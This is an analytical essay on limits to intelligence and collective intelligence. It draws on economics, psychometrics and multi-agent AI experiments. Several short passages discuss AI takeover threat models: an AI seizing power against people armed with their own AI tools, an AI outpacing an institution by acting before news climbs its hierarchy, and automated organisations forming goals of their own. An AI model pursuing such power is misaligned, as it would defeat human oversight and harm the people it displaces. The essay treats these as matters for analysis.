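In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that human ability lies mostly in civilisation rather than in brains. A smart person who grew up alone in the jungle, he wrote, would be "but a hairless ape". It is taking billions of people and thousands of years to build an AI more intelligent than a person, so Chollet saw no reason why that AI could build a better one by itself. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase output if nothing else in the factory changes.

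Chollet also noted that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) agrees that the people who most influenced history typically owed their influence to more than intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this is weak evidence about AI, since Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster.

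Yudkowsky's main objection in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (published by MIRI, a research institute Yudkowsky co-founded) is that Chollet's argument would also support false conclusions. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the smartest of them doesn't build rockets, but it would be wrong to conclude that people can't reach the Moon. A few families came close to testing whether surroundings are enough by raising chimpanzees at home. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began to raise a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. Over nine months she learned to respond to many spoken requests, but she never spoke. Another chimpanzee, Viki, learned to say about four words after years of training.

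A better brain in the same surroundings can therefore make an enormous difference, but the difference between chimpanzees and people may be a special case. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-old children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tests of space, quantity and cause. The children did about twice as well on tests of social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. If Henrich is right, our ancestors gained so much because they became good enough at learning from one another for culture to accumulate. A species can cross that threshold only once, so a further improvement in intelligence might bring much less.

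Chollet's jungle example doesn't show that it would bring less. If what a person achieves is their ability multiplied by the culture they can draw on, a genius without culture achieves nothing, but doubling someone's ability still doubles what they achieve. An AI system also wouldn't lack culture, because it starts with much of what people have written. Yudkowsky adds that it might not even need human writing, since AlphaGo Zero overtook people without seeing a human game. However, a computer cannot replay the physical world as it can replay Go.

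The conveyor belt is a better argument, and it has an exact form. If a share *p* of the time a project takes goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times faster. If thinking takes 80 per cent of the time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times faster. If it takes 20 per cent, the project becomes only 1.25 times faster.

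Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster would speed up progress about fiftyfold. By the formula, thinking would have to take about 98 per cent of their time. He also guesses that computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold. For a full fivefold gain, waiting for computers would have to take about 80 per cent of their time. These shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, so they can't both describe the same fixed routine. But researchers could change their routine, and Yudkowsky expects the faster thinkers to run smaller experiments that finish sooner.

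Chollet is therefore right that other parts of the system limit what a better mind can do, but a better mind could still change a lot. The size of the change depends on how much of the work is thinking and how easily the other parts can adapt, neither of which is measured in either essay.

### Why people don't add up

People exchange information slowly. Speech carries roughly 39 bits a second, while about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a single brain. Yudkowsky blames this slow communication for the World team's loss to Kasparov, who played alone against thousands of people.

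Slow communication matters more as a group grows, because a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Most organisations deal with this by having people report to managers. The table shows what happens if every manager has ten subordinates.

| People | Pairs of people | Reporting lines | Steps from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55 | 10 | 1 |
| 111 | 6,105 | 110 | 2 |
| 1,111 | 616,605 | 1,110 | 3 |
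| 11,111 | 61,721,605 | 11,110 | 4 |

The hierarchy replaces 62 million possible conversations with about 11,000, but news from the bottom must then pass through several people. If a fifth of what matters is lost at each step, 41 per cent reaches the top after four steps. Some of the loss is deliberate, because members have goals of their own. In the years before 2016, managers at the American bank Wells Fargo pressed employees to meet sales targets, so employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

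Extra people also can't speed up work that has to happen in order, so an organisation can do a huge amount of work at once and still react slowly. A modern chip goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps over about three months, and a factory with twice as many workers would still need about that long for each chip.

The limit on collective intelligence that matters most to the question of a ceiling is that every idea has to come from somebody. Suppose many people each have one idea for solving a problem, and the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 100 ideas will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from 10,000 people to a million therefore adds only about one standard deviation, and even less if people think alike.

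Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted the biochemist Katalin Karikó, who had failed to win grants for her research on messenger RNA. She shared a Nobel prize in 2023 for work that made the main covid vaccines possible. Other scientists eventually recognised the idea's value, but that depended on Karikó continuing to work on it.

### Team size and new ideas in science

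If large groups struggle to come up with new ideas, large scientific teams should produce less original papers. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tested this on more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a disruption index:

D = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the references. The index is 1 if the paper completely replaces the work it built on, and −1 if later authors always cite it together with that work. Wu and colleagues found that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers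 by the same scientist in teams of different sizes.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, reply that the index penalises long reference lists. The more papers a team cites, the more likely a later author is to cite one of them too, and larger teams cite more. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until the lists were equally long, the larger teams scored as more disruptive. Their new index compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Scores rise from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the new index identifies Nobel-winning papers much better than the old index.

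The deletion test is weak because it hides some of the earlier work that a large team's paper built on, which makes the paper look more original than it was. A better test compares papers whose reference lists really were the same length. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) did this with 9.4 million articles and found that papers with several authors were still more likely than solo papers to be among the 5 per cent that most clearly develop earlier work. Wu also co-wrote the original study, so this is not an independent check.

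Lin and colleagues also found a serious problem with the new index. A long list of obscure references makes almost any paper look disruptive. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, and ten of them also cite one of its obscure references, which no other later paper cites. The paper's score against that reference is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8, even though every later paper that cites the reference also cites the paper. One team that won a Nobel prize for extending another team's discovery scores −0.55 on the old index and 0.61 on the new one.

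The new index's success with Nobel papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because prizes reward important work whether it replaces earlier ideas or develops them. On balance, the evidence still slightly favours the view that small teams are more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, add that small teams' contributions can take a decade or more to show. But the length of a paper's reference list affects the old index far more than team size does, so the effect of team size on disruption may be small. Some discoveries, such as those made with particle accelerators, need large teams however team size affects originality.

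### Output, sales and late projects

In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more people to talk to. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) looked for a related pattern in 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. Doubling a team's size was associated with a 22 to 30 per cent fall in average output per member when the pattern of collaboration was held constant.

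The larger team still produces 1.40 to 1.56 times as much in total (2 × 0.70 to 2 × 0.78). If every doubling had the same effect, a team of 1,024 would have 512 times as many people as a team of two but produce only 21 to 55 times as much. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the main analysis with four software tools and found a negative link between team size and productivity with all of them.

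*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues the opposite, that the output of open-source projects grows faster than the number of contributors. Gote and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to poor data and to the choice of projects. Their own result may exaggerate how much coordination slows work, because they counted everyone who contributed code during a 42-week period. A popular project attracts many people who fix one small thing and leave, which lowers average output per contributor even if nobody works more slowly.

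Companies show a different pattern. *Relations between allometric scalings and fluctuations in complex systems* (2012) finds that the sales of Japanese firms grow roughly as the number of employees to the power of 1.3, so a firm with twice as many employees would have about 2.5 times the sales, or 23 per cent more per employee. Sales are a poor measure of what employees produce, since they include the value of everything a firm buys and resells, and large firms may also have more machinery per employee. A firm may also be large because it is successful, since a good product leads it to hire more people. But adjusting size to success is partly what firms are for, as managers can stop hiring when it no longer adds to profit, while an open-source project usually accepts anyone who wants to contribute.

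Large organisations are also less predictable than their plans suggest. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 computing projects in companies and American government agencies. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates because a few ran far over budget. About one in nine cost more than twice the estimate, and one project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. The true record is probably worse, because the data exclude abandoned projects.

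Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that problems spread between parts that depend on one another. If each problem causes an average of *r* further problems, one initial problem leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) problems, including the first. That is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9, so a modest increase in how tightly the parts depend on one another can make a delay disastrous. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation, but that doesn't show that problems spread this way in the real projects. Some managers may instead have chosen low estimates to get approval.

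*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* speculates that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel each other out. Its evidence is that academic science produces less and less for the money it spends. But this could also be because the easier discoveries came first, in which case even a perfectly organised science would slow down.

### A higher bar for AI

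Institutions are good evidence against a ceiling at the level of an individual. No one person could design and make a Blackwell chip, but people with ordinary brains do it together by dividing the work and using what earlier generations learned. Even if no AI system ever reasoned better than a good engineer, many such systems might together do what no engineer can do alone. Institutions are weaker evidence that a single mind could have much better ideas than the best person, because an institution's ideas still come from its members. But many of the limits on institutions, such as slow speech and forgotten knowledge, come from human biology, so they needn't apply to machines.

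The same facts make it harder for AI to outmatch society. A system that was better at optics than anyone at Zeiss would still need the company's equipment, its suppliers and its technicians' unwritten skills. This supports the DeepMind report's choice of large groups of experts as the standard for comparison, and companies and governments can become even harder to outmatch by using AI themselves. However, an AI system wouldn't have to be better than an institution at everything to defeat it, and might only have to act before news could pass through four levels of management.

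## Whether differences in ability compound in firms and economies

An AI system slightly better than the best people might add little to a large company, because the company's results also depend on its suppliers, its customers and luck. But small differences in ability can multiply into large differences in results. People differ in ability, so records of their test scores, jobs and pay give some idea of which effect is stronger.

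### Swedish conscripts

For decades the Swedish army tested nearly every young man in the country, usually at 18. The men took a written reasoning test, and a psychologist might also interview them to judge their maturity, persistence and emotional stability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) matched the scores to the jobs the men held in 2011.

Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man on the reasoning test, or an IQ of about 113. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, or 118, but earned a third as much. The heads of large companies had scored higher than doctors on the psychologists' leadership score, at 0.94 compared with 0.76. The two scores aren't fully independent, though, because the psychologists knew a man's reasoning score before they met him.

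*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) used the same army records for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The table gives the chief executives' average scores in standard deviations above the average man. The "non-cognitive ability" column shows the army's score for personality.

| Group | Number of men | Cognitive ability | Non-cognitive ability | Average income (thousand kronor) |
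|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, assets under 100 million kronor | 21,937 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 752 |
| Chief executives, 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1,773 |
| Chief executives, 1 to 10 billion | 672 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 3,402 |
| Chief executives, over 10 billion | 148 | 1.04 | 1.30 | 6,219 |
| Doctors | 9,384 | 1.21 | 0.74 | 834 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 572 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1,071 |

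The heads of the largest companies, those with assets of more than about $1.3 billion, were nearly as clever as doctors, but they stood out more for their combination of traits. Adams and colleagues weighted each trait by how well it predicted that a man would become a chief executive, giving non-cognitive ability 58 per cent, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. On this combined measure, the typical head of one of these companies scored higher than 95 per cent of men.

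That still leaves more than 60,000 men in the data with a better combination. Men at least as good as the typical head of a very large company were over a hundred times as likely to work in lower management as to run such a company. The three traits explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the size of chief executives' companies. They also explained little of the chief executives' higher pay. The heads of the largest companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for the traits.

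### Does ability level off among top earners?

If extra ability stopped being useful at some point, the highest earners would be no cleverer than people who earn slightly less. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found this pattern among 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Linköping University (2023) similarly reported no link between ability and differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and other high-status professions.

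Finland has very similar records, but *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found no plateau in them. Among 336,000 Finnish men, average ability rose fastest near the top of the pay scale, and 29 per cent of the best-paid 1 per cent had the highest of the army's nine ability grades. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports the same result for Norway. In both countries, the top 1 per cent of earners scored a standard deviation higher than those in the middle of the pay scale.

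Nobody knows why Sweden looks different. Terviö speculates that the countries may divide rich people's income differently between earnings and investment returns. Terviö also speculates that some men who later became rich may not have tried very hard on the Swedish army's test, which they took before their service began. Terviö notes that whatever caused the difference must have affected mostly the top tenth of earners.

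A plateau can appear even if ability always helps. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 are clever and earn £60,000 a year, while the rest earn £40,000. One person in a hundred in each group has a gift for selling that multiplies their pay by five. Everyone on £60,000 is clever, but only 10 of the 100 people on £200,000 or more are. Cleverness still raises pay by half for everybody, including those with the gift.

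The Swedish data contain something like this. Finance professionals earned more than doctors but scored much lower, so an income band with many finance professionals will have a lower average score than one full of doctors. Among chief executives alone, Adams and colleagues found that pay rose almost linearly with cognitive ability, even within the top 4 per cent of scores. The plateau among top earners is therefore weak evidence that extra ability stops being useful.

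### The top 1 per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project, tested the idea of a threshold more directly. School tests can't distinguish between the most able children, who all get nearly everything right, so the study used the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for people about five years older. Thirteen-year-olds in the top 1 per cent of ability get widely different scores on it. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 of these children into four groups by score and looked at what they had achieved about 25 years later.

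They concluded that the threshold is an illusion. In one analysis of the study's participants, 13.2 per cent of the highest-scoring quarter had gained a patent, compared with 4.8 per cent of the lowest-scoring quarter. The share with incomes in the top 5 per cent was 10.5 per cent in the highest quarter and 4.8 per cent in the lowest. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* adds that a child's level of ability predicted how much they would achieve, while the balance between their mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicted the field they would achieve it in.

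Some of the advantage may have come from high scores helping people get into selective universities, which admit students partly on their SAT results. Most of the highest-scoring quarter also never patented anything. But the gap in patents would be hard to explain if ability stopped mattering above an IQ of about 135.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman used the Swedish scores to argue that greater intelligence matters less for leadership than for technical work. Others can judge an engineer's bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a company head's strategy with confidence until years later. Beyond the forecast horizon, even a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb, so they expect intelligence to bring diminishing returns in long-range strategy.

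Barak and Edelman ask the reader to imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another that consists entirely of AI. If an AI chief executive could see hardly any further ahead than a person, the firms would be about equally matched. By the same reasoning, an AI system that tried to seize power would face people with AI tools of their own, not people as they were in 2022. They also expect that engineers could extract useful parts from an AI with long-term goals and use them without those goals.

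They cite evidence from Sweden that doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on intelligence tests than mayors and the heads of companies. If raw intelligence were the key to leadership, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

This inference is mistaken. Suppose that top jobs go to the one person in a thousand who is most suitable overall, and that suitability follows a bell curve and has only a 0.25 correlation with intelligence. The people in those jobs would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, but only about 0.85 (0.25 × 3.4) above it in intelligence, which matches the Swedish figure. Yet someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence would be about 11 times as likely to get a top job as someone of average intelligence. People that intelligent would hold only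 about 1 per cent of the jobs because there are so few of them.

Barak and Edelman make a better argument from how firms choose their leaders. Companies pay chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it were worth it. Adams and colleagues also studied nearly 1,700 executives who had moved between firms, and found that the cleverer ones did not make their firms more profitable. But theory doesn't predict a clear link in such data, because competition for able executives tends to turn any extra profit into extra pay.

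The division between short-term and long-term work is also less clear than the essay suggests. One reader pointed out that scientists pursue long programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton spent years on an approach to the Poincaré conjecture before Grigori Perelman used it in a proof, while many chief executives worry mainly about the next quarter's results. Another reader noted that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works.

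An AI-run firm might also beat a human-run one without seeing any further ahead. Suppose a project has 100 tasks that must be done in order, AI engineers need an hour for each, and a human chief executive then takes eight hours to approve it. The project would take 900 hours, but only 100 if an AI chief executive approved each task immediately. The human could let an AI adviser approve most of the work, but would then be in charge of much less. Barak and Edelman may be right about the limits of strategy, but people could still lose to a system that makes ordinary decisions faster.

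### The O-ring model

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed in cold weather. Thousands of other parts had worked. The economist Michael Kremer based a model of production on this kind of failure in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). A product takes *n* steps, a different worker does each one, and a single mistake makes the product worthless. If worker *i* succeeds with probability *q*ᵢ, the chance that the product works is

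*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Shockley's model of scientific output and Kremer's model both multiply factors together. Shockley's factors all describe one person, while Kremer's come from everyone in the firm, so each worker's mistakes also waste the others' work.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

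Scores of 99 and 99.9 per cent would look almost the same on an exam. But if these are two groups of workers' chances of getting each step of a project right, and one mistake ruins the project, the more reliable group produces nearly two and a half times as much over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the less reliable group produces practically nothing. With a tenth of the error rate, workers can complete a project ten times as long with about the same chance of success. A machine only slightly more reliable than the best people could therefore do some things that no team of people could.

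The model also explains why able workers would end up in the same firms. Suppose there are four workers, two with a success rate of *a* and two with a success rate of *b*, and two firms whose products each take two steps. If the firms sort workers by ability, the expected number of working products is *a*² + *b*². If each firm hires one worker of each kind, it is 2*ab*. The difference is

*a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* = (*a* − *b*)²

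which is always positive unless the workers are equally good. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, sorting gives 1.06 working products and mixing gives 0.90.

Able workers can end up in the same firms without anyone planning it. Replacing a 0.5 worker with a 0.9 worker adds 0.36 products if the firm's other worker is a 0.9, but only 0.20 if the other is a 0.5. A firm that already has an able worker can therefore offer higher pay to attract another. Jae Song and colleagues found in 2019 that high earners in the United States became more likely to work together between 1978 and 2013. This fits the model, though able people might also gather in the same firms because they like each other's company or the city.

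The weakest part of the model is the assumption that nobody notices a mistake until it has ruined the product. If workers can instead test each step immediately and repeat it when it fails, a worker who succeeds 99 per cent of the time needs an average of 101 attempts to complete 100 steps, and one who succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time needs 100.1. The better worker's advantage falls from nearly 150 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Software that engineers can test every few minutes is close to this case, while a rocket launch or a company merger is closer to Kremer's model.

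Small differences in ability also have larger effects when one person's decisions affect a large organisation. In 2008 Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive in the United States with the best would raise the value of the firm by 0.016 per cent. For a firm worth $100 billion, that is $16 million, which would help explain why large companies compete so hard for slightly better leaders. However, Gabaix and Landier inferred the figure from a model of pay and did not measure anyone's ability directly.

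### Test scores and national income

If ability compounds within firms, it might compound even more across a whole economy. The economist Garett Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider studied this in papers published in 2006 and 2010. Within a country, a person with one more IQ point typically earns about 1 per cent more. Jones and Schneider found that immigrants to the United States also earned about 1 per cent more for each extra point in the average IQ of the country they came from. But income per person is about 6 per cent higher in a country whose average IQ is one point higher.

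A ten-point gap implies a difference of about 10 per cent in pay by the first figure and about 80 per cent in national income by the second. If both figures measured the effect of ability, most of the benefit of a clever worker would go to other people.

In *Hive Mind* (2015), Jones suggests several ways this could happen. People with higher scores tend to save more, which pays for machines and buildings that raise everyone's wages. They may vote for better economic policies, and they also seem to cooperate more. Jones compared experiments at different American universities in which students repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or take advantage of them. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point rise in their university's average SAT score.

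Jones also used Kremer's model to explain why ability could matter so much for countries and so little for individuals. Suppose a rich country has delicate industries, in which any mistake ruins the product, and "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers can replace one good one. A worker slightly too unreliable for delicate work can take a foolproof job that pays nearly as well, because foolproof firms have to compete with the delicate industries for workers. In a country where hardly anybody is reliable enough for delicate work, almost everyone crowds into foolproof jobs and wages are low.

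The evidence for this is poor. Jones and Schneider took their national scores from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who published an average IQ for each of 185 countries in 2002. Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 of these countries and estimated the rest, mostly from neighbouring countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative, and a later version of the data based Angola's score on 19 people. Lynn, who believed that races differ in inherited intelligence, reported averages below 70 for much of sub-Saharan Africa. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the published tests from the region in 2010, they got an average of about 82, and doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. In 2020 the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use Lynn's data.

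Random errors in test scores would normally make the link with income look weaker than it is. But the errors in these scores may not be random. If researchers in poor countries tested children in orphanages or refugee camps, while researchers in rich countries tested ordinary schoolchildren, the errors would exaggerate the link. Jones and Schneider found that test scores predicted economic growth in 99.8 per cent of 1,330 statistical models, but running more models on the same data doesn't correct for this bias.

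Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used better data, from international school tests in mathematics and science, but for fewer countries. In 2012 they reported that countries scoring one standard deviation higher had grown about two percentage points a year faster since 1960. However, many of the tests took place towards the end of the growth period they were meant to explain. In 2017 Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared scores with growth in the years after the tests and found a much weaker link.

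Income can also raise test scores, through better food, health and schooling. The average American's score rose by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, far too quickly for genes to be the cause. Government also affects income. North and South Koreans share the same ancestry and had the same schools until 1945, yet South Koreans now earn more than twenty times as much. Workers who move from a poor country to a rich one often earn several times as much within months, though their abilities have hardly changed.

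This last fact is compatible with Jones's theory, since migrants gain abler colleagues, but they also gain better machines, roads and courts. We therefore can't use the difference between 1 per cent and 6 per cent to measure how much ability compounds, because it may mostly reflect other advantages of rich countries.

### Working with someone who is better at everything

Other forces reduce the effects of differences in ability. One is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. Suppose a software company needs a page of instructions for every page of code. Ada can write six pages of either in an hour, while Ben can write one page of code or three pages of instructions. If they work separately, Ada finishes three pages of each in an hour, and Ben finishes three-quarters of a page of each.

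If they work together, Ben should write only instructions, where Ada's lead is smallest. Ada spends 45 minutes on code and 15 on instructions, and together they finish four and a half pages of each, compared with three and three-quarters when they work separately. If Ben's share is one page of each and Ada's is three and a half, both get more than they would alone, and Ada gets three and a half times as much as Ben instead of four times as much.

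Ben is useful because Ada's time is limited. If Ada were an AI system, the company could run a second copy, which would write Ben's three pages in half an hour. If running the copy cost a tenth of a finished page per hour, that half hour would cost a twentieth of a page, and nobody would pay Ben more than that for an hour's work. Comparative advantage would still guarantee that Ben has something to trade, but not that the trade pays enough to live on.

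Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power is scarce and has more valuable uses than replacing them. This is possible, but if the cost of computing keeps falling faster than the number of valuable uses grows, companies will eventually use AI for those jobs too.

### Copying and competition

Rivals can often copy a good idea without being as clever as the person who had it. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that competitors usually learned how a new product or process worked within about a year. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

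Copying can greatly limit how far a leader gets ahead. Suppose one firm improves its methods by 20 per cent a year and another by 10 per cent. Without copying, the first would be about 2.4 times as productive as the second after ten years. If the second can copy everything the first was doing a year earlier, the first will never be more than 20 per cent ahead. An AI system that made brilliant discoveries might therefore enrich everyone while giving its owner only a modest lead over other companies.

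Competition can shrink an advantage or magnify it. If one bakery makes a loaf for £1.00 and the others make it for £1.10, the better bakery can charge just under £1.10 and earn nearly 10p a loaf. It can't supply the whole market, because its ovens can bake only so many loaves a day. A company whose software is 10 per cent better than its rivals' could supply every customer in the world at almost no extra cost, so it might win most of the market. AI systems are more like software than like bakeries, though they need chips and electricity to serve each customer.

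### When a lead grows

A lead can grow if the leader uses it to make further improvements, as when an AI company's best system helps design the next one. Whether it does grow depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Suppose that a leader's own efforts widen its lead by a share *g* each year, and that copying then removes a share *c* of it. The lead is multiplied each year by

(1 + *g*)(1 − *c*)

and grows only if this is more than 1. If *g* is 20 per cent and *c* is 30 per cent, the lead halves in about four years. If rivals can copy only 10 per cent of it a year, the lead doubles in about nine.

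Both numbers depend on the kind of work. A better mind adds most to *g* where mistakes are hard to detect and ruin the whole result, or where one good decision applies to millions of customers. It adds least where workers can test each step cheaply, or where everyone is waiting for the same slow experiment. Copying is easy when a product reveals how it works, and hard when the method depends on unwritten skills, as in chipmaking.

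An AI company has some control over how much rivals can copy. If it sells access to its best system, rivals can study the answers and train their own systems on them. If it keeps the system for its own use, rivals have much less to copy, but the company gives up income that would have helped pay for its next system.

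## Organisations made up of AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They could work together without the slow speech and forgetting that limit human organisations. A large enough team might do more than any human organisation, even if no agent in it was cleverer than a person. Experiments with such teams have had mixed results so far, partly because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

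### What changes when the members are software

An AI organisation that needed a thousand more specialists could train one and copy it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the specialist could first learn from many lifetimes of simulated or recorded experience, and that its owner could switch the copies off when demand fell. Copies can also pool what they learn if each calculates how its own experience should change the model's parameters and they all apply the average change.

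An AI manager could keep track of far more than a human one. Suppose 10,000 agents each write a 1,000-word report every day. That is ten million words, or about a hundred long books. A person reading 250 words a minute would need four weeks without sleep to read one day's reports. An AI manager that took in a book every second would finish in under two minutes. Information would no longer have to pass through several layers of management. The manager would still need summaries, though, because current models can process only a limited amount of text at once.

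Today's teams of agents work more like an office than a single mind. Each agent usually has its own conversation with the model and learns what the others are doing from messages and shared files. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call the resulting loss of information a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A single agent avoids this loss because everything it has done so far is in one place.

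### Human-level members, superhuman organisation

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could surpass human organisations even if individual AI systems never became more able than people. As computing got cheaper, the owners of AI could run millions of human-level agents that split up problems as companies do. The agents might take orders from a central manager or trade services in a market. Some groups, such as a fully automated corporation, might act so coherently that they had goals of their own, different from those of their members.

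This argument is strongest for speed. If 10,000 agents were as able as a company's 10,000 employees, thought ten times as fast and worked 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do 42 times as much thinking. They could finish ten years of the company's desk work in about three months if they cooperated as well as people do.

It isn't clear that AI agents would gain as much from working in organisations as people do. Genewein and colleagues note that specialists in today's AI teams are often the same general model with different instructions, so most of the gains come from working in parallel. They leave open whether groups could do most research or only fairly narrow tasks. The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* advises against using human society as a guide at all, since groups of AI agents may soon stop resembling it.

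### One agent or a team

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and pooled their results, agents that debated as equals, agents under a manager, and a mixture of management and debate. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table gives the change in the average score compared with a single agent.

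| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another searches the news. Making a wall in Minecraft is harder to divide usefully. It takes three steps: looking up the recipe, putting the materials in place and crafting the object. One team of three agents assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. A single agent would have done the work of those two faster.

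Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. This is only a rough rule, because single agents scored 63 per cent on the office tasks and teams that debated as equals still did slightly better. The rule is also partly arithmetic, since a score of 63 per cent cannot rise by 81 per cent without passing 100 per cent.

Equal budgets allow a fair test of how to use a fixed amount of computing, but the argument for superhuman AI organisations is that they could use much more. Other experiments have simply added agents. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), several studies found that results peaked or levelled off at three to five agents. One study, in which agents voted without debating, found small but steady gains up to 40 agents. Another reported gains beyond a thousand agents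 that grew with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 to 1,000 helped only as much as going from 10 to 100.

Adding agents can also reduce performance. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that results first improved and then got worse as the number of copies of one model increased. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on logic and abstract algebra fell by 27 per cent when the number of agents rose from one to eight. The amount of text the agents had to process grew with the square of their number.

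These results may not last. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well behind the best models of late 2026, and better models may be better at working together. But better models also need less help, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the advantage of teams shrank as the models improved.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

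Two copies of a model have the same parameters, so if training left a misconception, both have it. Their answers differ only because of their instructions and randomness in how the model chooses words. Correlated errors limit how much any crowd can gain from averaging its answers, and the errors of copies can be very highly correlated.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), up to 30 copies of a small model answered each question, read one another's answers and revised their own twice. Judged by the variety of their final answers, 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematical problems. Discussion removed most of the variety on the mathematical problems, since 30 copies that reconsidered them without seeing the others' answers were equivalent to about six independent agents.

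Debate also did little for accuracy. Reconsidering an answer alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and the results of a real debate differed from that by at most three points. Much of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from reconsidering the answer.

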